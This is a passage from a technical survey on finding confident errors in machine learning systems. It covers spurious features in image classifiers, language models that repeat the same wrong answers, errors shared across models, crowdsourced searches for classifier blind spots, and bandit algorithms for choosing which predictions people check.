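Another approach is to stop the network from relying on the misleading feature. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a network to reduce its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. When Jones and colleagues used it, the trained networks had similar accuracy across groups before the confidence threshold was raised, and raising it improved accuracy on the worst group in all five datasets.

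Learning to classify birds correctly against unusual backgrounds does not by itself teach a network to recognise unknown objects. Ming and colleagues tried group DRO and four other methods meant to make networks ignore the training environment. The best result on Waterbirds at *r* = 0.7 lowered the share of empty scenes that the network failed to flag as unknown from 74.22% to 70.79%, a change far smaller than the variation between runs.

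Zhang and Ranganath, in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), dispute the pessimistic conclusion. They weight each training image by *p*(*y*)/*p*(*y*|*z*), where *y* is the label and *z* now stands for the background. If both birds are equally common and *r* = 0.9, a matching image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a mismatched one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Matching and mismatched images then have equal total weight, so the background no longer predicts the bird. For feature-based scores, they also penalise the network for keeping information about the background. Without the weights, this penalty would also remove information about the bird, because bird and background are correlated in the raw data.

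They report that their method substantially improves both output-based and feature-based detection of unknown objects on familiar backgrounds. They also found that results on Waterbirds depend on the random seed used to generate the images, which is one reason their figures differ from those of Ming and colleagues. In their tests of ordinary training, a feature-based score sometimes did worse on Waterbirds than an output-based one.

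These remedies require someone to know which feature is misleading, or to have a stand-in for it, such as a photo's border for its background. They also need some training images in which the usual pairing fails. At *r* = 1 there are no such images to give extra weight to, just as there were no red oval berries in the training data.

### Larger pretrained networks

More recent work starts from networks pretrained on large image collections. Zohrabi and colleagues compared 12 novelty scores on a pretrained 50-layer network whose features they left unchanged. On Waterbirds at *r* = 0.9, the highest-probability score failed to flag 87.9% of the empty scenes. A nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the closest training images, missed only 4.8%. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores.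 This may partly explain Ming and colleagues' poor results, since they trained their networks on the biased images.

Zohrabi and colleagues also propose their own novelty score, SPROD. It averages the features of each class and uses these averages to classify the training images. Misclassified images probably share a spurious feature with the class they were assigned to, so SPROD gives them a separate average and then refines the groups. The score is the distance to the nearest average. SPROD works without anyone identifying the spurious feature, but the training set still needs some images in which that feature and its usual class don't appear together.

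With CLIP, a larger model pretrained on images and their captions, SPROD failed to flag 2.94% of the empty Waterbirds scenes. CLIP can also detect novel images by comparing them with the class names, without training on Waterbirds. Published figures for one such method range from 5.87% to 25.66%, so small differences between scores on this dataset mean little.

### What planted features leave open

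The success on Waterbirds did not carry over to photographs with natural correlations. Zohrabi and colleagues tested the 50-layer network on four other datasets. UrbanCars has cars pasted onto city or country scenes, beside an object that acts as a second misleading feature. Animals MetaCoCo has photos of 26 kinds of animal, two of which are held out as unknown. Spurious ImageNet has real photos that contain a misleading feature without the object it usually appears with, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. The table again gives the percentage of novel images let through.

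| Score | Waterbirds (planted) | UrbanCars (planted) | CelebA (natural) | Animals MetaCoCo (natural) | Spurious ImageNet (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 87.9 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 83.8 | 74.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.2 | 39.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 90.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.8 | 42.5 | 94.4 | 79.9 | 70.4 |
| SPROD | 4.7 | 19.0 | 93.7 | 70.1 | 58.0 |

The Mahalanobis score was much better than the highest probability on both planted datasets but worse on the animals and on Spurious ImageNet. A developer who chose a detector by its results on Waterbirds could make the system less safe. The comparison does not isolate the effect of planted versus natural features, because the animal and ImageNet tasks also have many more classes. The Spurious ImageNet photos are also unusually hard, since its makers chose images that networks consistently misclassify.

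Part of the difference may come from what a network learned in pretraining. It may well have learned that bird feeders go with hummingbirds, but it cannot have learned a correlation that an experimenter invented afterwards. With an invented correlation, its features may therefore still separate birds from empty scenes. Detection could also be easier in Waterbirds because every familiar image contains a pasted bird and the empty scenes do not.

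Natural photographs make it harder to identify the cause of an error. In CounterAnimals, a set of animal photos, CLIP models are less accurate when the background is uncommon for the animal. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the background cannot explain the whole gap. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) considers it infeasible to balance real image data for every possible misleading feature. It also finds that networks rely on such features even when the correlation in training is weak, but that heavily biased networks can still be accurate when the test images lack the feature. The harm in use therefore depends on how often the feature appears with the wrong label. Experimenters set this frequency in Waterbirds but have to measure it elsewhere.

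## Language models that repeat the same wrong answer

An image classifier gives each label a probability, but a language model writes text. A common way to estimate its confidence is to ask it the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words, and measure how much the answers differ. If they differ a lot, the system defers.

In the simplest version, uncertainty is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. Suppose a model doesn't know a poet's birth year and guesses evenly among five years. Two answers then differ 80% of the time. Now suppose it confuses the poet with a namesake and gives the same wrong year in 98% of its answers. Two answers then differ only about 4% of the time, as they would if 98% of the answers were right. Sampling more answers would measure that 4% more precisely, but it would not show whether the repeated answer is right.

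Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model repeats the same wrong answer to hard science questions with four options. Members of a graduate course put each question to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 50 times. In 77% of cases at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though each wrote their own prompts. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the majority answer stayed the same in content in only 56% of cases, so reordering the options would expose some of these errors. A few questions may also have a wrong answer key. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but in a small test of the newer Claude Opus 4.7, 36% of the high-agreement answers were still wrong.

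### Missing definitions

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* studies an error whose cause is known. A contract uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit, and a later clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answers wrongly when it sees only the clause and correctly when it also sees the definition. The clause would read the same if the contract defined the term broadly, just as the berry photographs were the same in both worlds. In the contract case, however, an experimenter can add the missing fact without changing anything else.

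The gap can easily arise in practice because many systems show the model only a few passages retrieved from a long document. In the study's retrieval tests on contracts, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets included the relevant definition.

The researchers invented a vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group, mixing common words given new meanings, made-up words, and words with their usual meanings. They also used real contracts, glossaries from Reddit communities and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. Models drafted four-option questions from this material, and GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-astra and two versions of DeepSeek Flash answered them with and without definitions. In a separate test, the two GPT models followed a new meaning given in the prompt at least 95% of the time, so their errors on the main questions are unlikely to come from an inability to apply a definition.

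The table shows results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the invented vocabulary, without definitions. The AUROC columns show how well each signal separates wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Type of word | Error rate | Errors repeated in all ten samples | AUROC of disagreement | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 44% | 44% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Made-up word | 25% | 30% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
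| Usual meaning | 15% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| All | 29% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The entropy of the votes, which measures how evenly the ten answers spread over the four options, also had an AUROC of 0.62. Made-up words were the rarest, but common words with new meanings caused more errors and gave less warning, because a familiar word supplies a plausible wrong answer while an unfamiliar one at least shows that something is missing. A majority vote over the ten samples did not correct 65% of the errors on these common words.

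Adding the source definition gave the model information it could not supply itself and raised accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of the term, accuracy reached only 71%, because the explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong.

Confidence also became more informative once a definition was available. When the researchers gave Jev, a model that reports a confidence score for its answers, explanations drafted from the source, the score's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.82 on the invented vocabulary and from 0.64 to 0.87 on contracts. The explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so part of the gain may come from errors that were easier to detect. The researchers did not repeat the ten-sample test with definitions.

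On real contracts, definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy only from 79% to 84%, correcting 163 of 320 errors but introducing 83 new ones. Some definitions referred to other parts of the document, and some questions were faulty. An author checked 27 questions, chosen mostly because two models had disagreed about them, and rejected 14. Removing those 14 did not change the count of repeated errors on the invented vocabulary, which stayed at 93 of 229.

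### Errors that survive rewording

Rephrasing a question might stop a model from repeating the same wrong answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* to separate two kinds of confident error. They rephrase a question that the model got wrong, and vary the instructions and the amount of randomness. They call the error a semantic illusion if any version produces the right answer, and a confabulation if every version produces a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt.

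Researchers tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of errors were recoverable, 36% were persistent, and the models expressed doubt in the remaining 2%. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" cut the persistent share to 4% and raised the share with expressed doubt to 32%. Allowing the models to admit ignorance therefore exposed most of the persistent errors. On average, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of persistent errors before the change and half of those that remained after it, though results varied widely between detectors.

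An error can be persistent even if the model gives a different wrong answer each time. A model that makes up a new year for every version of a question fails them all, but sampling would catch the error. Whether an error counts as persistent or recoverable also depends on how many versions are tried, since a single lucky guess makes it recoverable. Still, the distinction predicted which remedies worked. Only methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of the persistent errors they detected, about 20%.

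### Training a model to mark its doubts

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The model earned 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it.

If an answer is right with probability *p*, omitting the marker earns 7*p* − 2 points on average and including it earns 3.5*p*, so omitting it is better when *p* is above about 57%. Training with this reward can teach a model to mark a type of question that it usually gets wrong, even if it gives the same answer every time. The reward provides no incentive to mark a question that looks like the ones the model usually gets right, such as a question about a contract clause whose terms seem to have their ordinary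 meanings.

On one test set, training cut factual errors without a marker from 48.5% to 4.3% of all wrong answers, by a rough classification of error types. The average improvement over six sets of factual questions was smaller. The model marked 59% of its wrong answers, up from 38%, which still left 41% unmarked.

### Comparing answers from different models

Another model may not repeat the same wrong answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* measures how much one model's answers differ in meaning from those of several others. If one model always gives 1921 as the poet's birth year and another always gives 1934, the disagreement appears only when their answers are compared with each other.

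On short factual questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing ten answers from one model with two from each of the five. For Mistral 7B on questions about a passage, the AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.82. Pooled over all five models and ten tasks, the gain was smaller, from 0.71 to 0.75.

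The method works best when models phrase the right answer similarly and make different mistakes. It does badly on summaries, where many different answers are good, and it can raise false alarms about a strong model when weaker ones disagree with it. On school mathematics problems, where Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models, the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63. The method also misses the error if the other models give 1921 too.

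### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to examine questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Ding made the same comparison between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on a small set of science questions. The table shows how often both models in a pair chose the same wrong option.

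| Models compared | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from 71 models (Helm leaderboard) | 60% | 33% |
| Pairs from 349 models (HuggingFace leaderboard) | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (15 questions) | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (14 questions) | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 (12 questions) | 50% | 27% |

The chance baseline for the leaderboards is accurate only if models are equally likely to pick each wrong option, which is rarely true. Ding's baseline accounts for each model's preference for certain option letters, but the result for Opus could be luck because there were so few questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

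Models' errors overlapped to a similar degree on questions that used invented vocabulary with missing definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In one physics problem from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models set up the calculation in the same way and all answered that a particle makes 2,500 revolutions in an accelerator, when the correct answer was 3,536.

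Shared errors limit majority voting more than they limit deferring to a person when models disagree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so a system that acted only when all 15 agreed, and otherwise asked a lawyer, would have acted wrongly on at most 1.6% of questions. It would, however, have had to ask the lawyer whenever any model disagreed, even if only the weakest one did.

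The share of questions that every model gets wrong can be larger than correlations between pairs of models predict. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine this share when there are three or more models.

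### Choosing models that differ

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a more varied pair of models may help only a little. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share of false claims that both accept is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, whereas halving both error rates instead reduces it to 4.2%. Even if the more accurate models had a correlation of 0.7, the share would be only 7.3%. But each model would then fail to catch 73% of the other's errors, compared with 49% for the original pair.

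Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models using simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Selecting models by their behaviour may work somewhat better than selecting by family. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five from 38 models according to how differently the models wrote. These groups gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups.

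Some shared errors are detectable without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues present each model with a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The contradiction reveals those 6 errors. If both models reject the true claim in the other 4 pairs, their answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones. Two models that always read "Trademarks" in the broad sense would likewise never contradict themselves or each other.

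## Asking people to invent inputs that fool a model

Someone who knows that contracts often redefine ordinary words can write a question that exposes the "Trademarks" error, even if every model gives the same wrong answer every time. That knowledge comes from outside the models and their training data. Several research groups have therefore paid people to invent cases that a model will get wrong.

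### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues tried this on two classifiers meant to keep advertisements off unsuitable web pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Random checking rarely finds missed hate speech, because fewer than 1 in 1,000 pages contain any. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a checker has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that passed as harmless. Those pages will also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier flagged.

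Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, submitted the addresses of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for each error that trusted judges confirmed.

The researchers had to redesign the task several times. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether a page had counted, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's decision immediately. Workers then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were much easier to find than missed hate speech. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. In response, the researchers split the job into two tasks, one for missed offensive pages and one for false alarms.

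The last change replaced the flat bonus, which paid as much for a borderline case as for a confident error. In the final version, workers earned the full 50 cents for an error the classifier made with nearly 100% confidence, and less for one it made with 75% confidence. They also earned a small bonus for a page that the classifier got right with low confidence, such as 60%.

For comparison, other people inspected equal numbers of pages from each band of the confidence score. This standard check finds more errors than a random sample because it includes more low-confidence pages. For adult content, the classifier was wrong on 16% of the inspected pages and more than 25% of the pages that workers submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. These percentages don't show which method takes less work per error, because a checker only reads a page, while a worker has to search for one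 and can drop it after seeing how the classifier labels it.

Most errors from the standard check were near misses. A quarter of those that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence, so no deferral threshold would have sent them to a person.

Attenberg and colleagues found evidence that these errors cluster in blind spots by training a new classifier on only the pages that had fooled the old one. The new classifier did well on other pages that workers had found but poorly on errors found by the standard check. The workers may have caused some of this clustering, since anyone paid for finding one page has a good reason to look for more like it.

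Ipeirotis, one of the researchers, discussed the study's 2015 journal version in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science. He argued that machine learning systems assume a "closed world" made up of the data at hand, whereas people can think of examples missing from that data. By then, he was asking financial analysts to come up with kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet.

### Contradict the Machine

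Workers in Beat the Machine had to guess where the classifier was weak. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gave workers a hint. Its system first uses a standard method for building decision trees to fit short, readable rules to the classifier's confident predictions. For example, one rule might be that a film review containing "best" but not "bad" gets a confident positive label.

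A worker then sees a review that fits the rule and that the classifier confidently labelled positive. If the review is actually negative, the worker reports it as an error. Otherwise, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule, such as "The best thing about this film is that it ends." A worker who cannot think of a rewrite can reject the task.

A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next, treating each rule like a slot machine with an unknown payout. A discovery is worth one point, and every action by a worker has a fixed cost. Suppose 10% of the reviews under a rule are already confident errors, workers can rewrite all the others, and half of the rewrites fool the classifier. Showing that rule then produces an error with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The system has to estimate these rates as it goes, so it uses Thompson sampling to divide its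 questions between rules that have produced errors and rules it has barely tried.

Vandenhof and Law tested the method on film reviews, food reviews and text messages. They removed a cluster of similar examples from each training set to create blind spots. They compared the new method with that of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which searches a fixed pool of unlabelled cases. The new method's total score (discoveries minus costs) was 67.5% higher on film reviews, 32.1% on food reviews and 68.5% on text messages.

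The rules seem to matter more than the bandit algorithm, which did little better than choosing rules at random. Without any rules, workers did far worse on food reviews and text messages, but not on film reviews, where the rules described the classifier's confident predictions poorly, with a precision of 60.7%.

The classifiers in this study were based only on which words a text contained, not their order, which probably made them easy to fool with irony. A rewritten review may also be unlike anything a real reviewer would write.

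### The CATS4ML challenge

Aroyo and Paritosh avoided artificial examples by asking for real, unaltered photographs. Their public challenge, CATS4ML, ran until April 2021. Participants searched 1.3 million photos from Open Images, a public collection, for errors involving 24 chosen labels, according to the organisers' slides, *CATS4ML* (2021).

Participants submitted a photo with a label and earned points if human raters disagreed with the average score that several models gave that label. If the models mistook bagels for doughnuts, the photo could earn points twice, once for the wrongly accepted label "doughnut" and once for the wrongly rejected label "bagel". Averaging over several models favours errors that many of them share, and comparing the models with each other would miss those errors.

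Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) describes the kinds of error the organisers had in mind. Some photos show rare subjects, such as an unusual breed of dog. Others are tricky because of the angle or framing, although context makes the answer obvious to a person. A racing car seen from an odd angle through heat haze on the track is both rare and tricky.

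The challenge drew 13,000 submissions. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) reports that the organisers derived failure modes from them and built a test set of "black-swan" cases. If every submission was a different photo-label pair, they covered about 0.04% of the 31 million possible pairs.

That small share was also not random. The slides advise participants to search for a label such as "muffin" and look through the results for photos without one. This quickly finds things that models wrongly label as muffins, but not the muffins they miss. Workers in the early versions of Beat the Machine similarly drifted towards the easier kind of error.

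### Describing what a model should know

Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, asked people to help explain a classifier's errors on existing photos. In one example, the classifier labels a kitchen as a conference room. In the "should-know" task, workers see a computer-generated list of the objects in the photo and their relationships. They correct the list, add anything missing and mark what is essential for recognising the scene, such as the oven and the sink. In the "really-knows" task, different workers see the photo with highlights on the pixels that most influenced the prediction. They name the objects in the highlighted areas, such as a chair and the ceiling.

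Comparing the two lists suggests that the classifier relied on the chair rather than the oven. The system then flags similar photos that have high-confidence predictions as likely errors of the same kind.

To test this, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues planted nine biases in classifiers of indoor scenes. For example, in the training photos, beds appeared only in bedrooms and kitchens never had ovens. Workers annotated 300 photos from each of two collections, and the method identified every planted bias except one that affected only 13 photos in one of the collections. It also found errors that nobody had planted, such as hospital rooms labelled as bathrooms because they contained a sink and a counter.

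The two tasks together improved precision, the share of flagged photos that were confident errors, by 26% compared with using no workers. Adding the should-know task to the other one accounted for only 5%. It may also be easier to say what a kitchen should contain than what matters in other settings. Workers who did not know which berries were poisonous might well treat colour as essential, just as the classifier did.

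### Language models in place of people

In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) compared people with a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each received text that a smaller model had misjudged with a confidence of at least 0.65, and proposed an explanation that might cover similar errors. Each then guessed at a different weakness and wrote new training examples for both the explanation and the guess. The researchers retrained the smaller model on these examples and counted its confident errors on new test data.

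The table shows the reduction in confident errors, summed over two smaller models (BERT and Llama 2 7B) and two ways of altering the test texts. The first column of results is for a simpler remedy, retraining on known errors with corrected labels.

| Task | Corrected labels | Examples by GPT-3.5 | Examples by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| Is a film review positive? | 7% | 24% | 19% |
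| Does a sentence answer a question? | 14% | 23% | 3% |

People did best where the task was familiar. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed. On the question-answering task, several participants did not understand the task, and in one test their examples increased the number of confident errors. The 168 participants cost $1,072 and GPT-3.5 cost $46. Since GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, the comparison probably understates what a language model can now do. But the errors came from texts that software had altered by swapping words or characters, so the results may not hold for errors on ordinary text.

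Language models can also propose the spurious features. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text has the pattern. For instance, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" in a well-known set of sentence pairs, but a classifier trained on these pairs may not use the word. To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, a different model checks the edits, and the system measures whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

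This test confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar classifier trained on the same data. It confirmed none for classifiers that label text as positive or negative, so the system does not automatically accept the patterns the language model proposes.

Before any editing, UNMASK looks for training examples that have the pattern but not the usual label, and checks whether the classifier tends to give them the usual label anyway. In the berry example it would find none, because every red berry in the training data is edible, so it would discard colour as a candidate even though the classifier relies on it completely.

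Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, had GPT-5.2 write whole test questions for other language models, using web searches and code to establish the right answers. The system either moves to a new topic or varies a question it has already asked. It favours questions whose variants the model has often got wrong, but also tries those with few variants so far. Across 12 models and five starting benchmarks, error rates ranged from 31% to 90%, and a question cost less than $0.10. Huang and colleagues did not measure confidence, so an unknown share of these mistakes could have been made with low confidence.

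### What the payment rewards

A worker who is paid whenever a model disagrees with the judges can profit from questions that have no clear answer. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that in many language tasks, careful people often disagree for good reasons. A careful person could therefore score 0% on a test set made only of cases that a model got "wrong".

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) addresses this by rewarding questions that people can answer and models cannot. Five trivia experts wrote 399 questions and competed for prizes of $500, $250 and $100, based on a score that combines both requirements. CATS4ML's organisers used human raters for a similar purpose, since they wanted only photos that people can interpret reliably.

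Paying people for each error can also lead them to submit many errors of the same kind. In Beat the Machine, the hundredth page of one kind could earn as much as the first. Huang and colleagues suggest a measure of success that caps how many errors of each kind count. With a cap of five, 100 errors of one kind are worth 5 points, while five errors in each of ten kinds are worth 50. To pay people by a similar rule, someone would first have to decide which errors are of the same kind.

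### Why a success rate is not an error rate

The errors people find show that a model has a blind spot, but not how common such errors are. Suppose workers find 50 hateful pages that a filter passed with full confidence. Those could be nearly all that exist, or 50 out of 100,000. If the workers had found none, the filter could still have a blind spot for a kind of page that nobody thought of.

The share of attempts that succeed depends heavily on who is searching and how. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with three automated methods, all of which used GPT-5.2 to write the questions. When the methods started from a general-knowledge benchmark, the model got 46%, 67% or 86% of the questions wrong, depending on the method. When they started from a programming benchmark, the figures were 38%, 46% and 90%.

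People differ in the same way. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) followed crowd workers over many rounds as they wrote examples to fool a model that never changed. Their success rate was fairly steady, varying between rounds because some workers were better at fooling the model than others. When the researchers kept updating the model, the success rate fell over time, which shows that the model became harder for such workers to fool. The success rate would not reflect errors that the workers did not think of.

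Comparing models on examples that people invented to fool one of them can also mislead. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) finds that such examples tend to lower every model's score, but lower the targeted model's score the most. That model can therefore rank below another that makes just as many mistakes in ordinary use.

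## Choosing which confident predictions a person should check

Paying people to invent inputs can show that a classifier has a blind spot, but the classifier's owner may also have thousands of real cases that it has labelled with high confidence. Some of those labels are wrong, but checking is expensive, so a person can check only a small share of them. Choosing the least confident predictions mostly finds known unknowns, and choosing at random wastes most checks on correct predictions.

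Lakkaraju and colleagues published the first algorithm for this problem. It treats the classifier as a black box, using only its labels and confidence scores, and doesn't need the training data. The designer picks one label for which mistakes are serious, such as "harmless" in a content filter. The pool of candidates for checking is every unchecked case that the classifier gave that label with confidence above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.65.

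### Treating groups of cases as slot machines

The algorithm first divides the pool into groups with short descriptions. Each candidate description combines a few conditions on the features, such as "white fur and a pale background". Its penalty is lower if it is short and if the cases it matches resemble each other, in both features and confidence, more than they resemble the rest. The algorithm repeatedly adds the description that covers the most remaining cases per unit of penalty, until every case belongs to a group. The classifier probably handled cases with similar features and confidence in the same way, so an error in one makes an error in another more likely.

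The algorithm then treats each group as a slot machine, as *Contradict the Machine* does with its rules. A check earns one point if it reveals an error, minus up to 0.2 points for the person's effort. After checking one random case from every group, the algorithm always picks the group with the highest value of

(average points so far) + √(2 log *n* / *n*ᵢ)

where *n*ᵢ is the number of checks in that group and *n* the number in all groups. The second term is large for groups with few checks, so the algorithm returns to them occasionally even if they have produced no errors.

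Each error found leaves one fewer to find, whereas a slot machine's payout normally stays the same. The algorithm therefore gives older checks less weight in both terms. A check's weight is the number of cases left in the group now, divided by the number left just after that check. In a group of 100, the first check has a weight of 50/99, or about 0.5, once the person has made 50 checks there.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which they knew why the classifier would fail.

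| Data | Difference between training and test cases | Label searched |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences about films | Training lacked some subgroups of negative sentences | Positive |
| 10,000 subjective and objective sentences | Training lacked some subgroups | Objective |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Training used electronics, testing used books | Positive |
| 25,000 photos of cats and dogs | Training had only black dogs and no black cats | Cat |

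The budget for checks was 20% of the pool. The grouping concentrated the errors. Their entropy, which measures how evenly they spread over the groups, was 32% to 37% lower than when the researchers shuffled the cases among groups of the same sizes. With these groups, the rule for choosing between them did better than the standard alternatives on three datasets but slightly worse than one alternative on the Amazon reviews. The full method also beat random checks, checks of the least confident predictions, and two methods that picked the cases least similar to the training data.

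One group of photos showed white chihuahuas, another showed brown dogs and a third showed white cats. The algorithm soon checked few of the white cats, which the classifier had seen in training, and kept checking the dogs until no chihuahuas were left.

### Finding the same error many times

If a search gives every error the same number of points, the tenth misclassified chihuahua counts as much as the first, although the classifier's owner learns little from it. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that such a search returns a cluster of very similar errors. They made their own version of the cat and dog data, with no black cats in the training set, and searched the photos that the classifier had labelled as dogs. The first five errors found by the best bandit policy were mostly tabby cats near a cage.

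Their alternative rewards errors for how much of the pool they help to explain:

*U* = sum over all cases *x* in the pool of *c*(*x*) · (similarity of *x* to the nearest error found)

Here *c*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. An error far from all previous ones can raise this sum a lot, especially in a crowded part of the pool, while a near copy of an earlier error barely changes it.

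Suppose a pool contains ten photos, all labelled as dogs with a confidence of 0.9. Six look like tabbies and four look like black cats, though some may really show dogs. Two photos from the same group have a similarity of 0.9, and two from different groups have a similarity of 0. The person has found one error among the tabby photos and has one check left. Another tabby photo has an 80% chance of being an error, and a black-cat photo has a 30% chance.

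| Next check | Expected errors found | Gain in *U* if it is an error | Expected gain in *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tabby | 0.8 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09 | 0.07 |
| A black cat | 0.3 | 0.9 × (1 + 3 × 0.9) = 3.33 | 1.00 |

The tabby is the better prediction to check if the goal is to find as many errors as possible. The black cat is better for coverage, and still would be if its chance of being an error were only 3%.

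In practice, nobody knows these chances in advance. Bansal and Weld's algorithm starts with an estimate based on the classifier's confidence, then moves it towards the error rate the person has found among similar cases. At each step, the person checks the case with the highest expected gain. On the same four tasks, the algorithm achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit, which was not designed to maximize coverage. It reached 48% to 74% of the coverage that a similar search would achieve if given the locations of all the errors.

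Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, tested the coverage algorithm on Bansal and Weld's data. They drew 1,000 random pools of 1,000 cases from each dataset and allowed 100 checks per pool. On all four datasets, checking the least confident predictions achieved more coverage than the algorithm did, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had found. The two studies used pools of different sizes and different networks for the photos, which may explain the conflict.

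Maurer and Bennette attribute the problem to the measure. Most of the reward for an error depends on the classifier's confidence in the cases around it, so an error made at 0.66 confidence, which is much easier to find, can receive almost as much reward as one made at 0.99 in the same place.

### Looking for more errors than the scores predict

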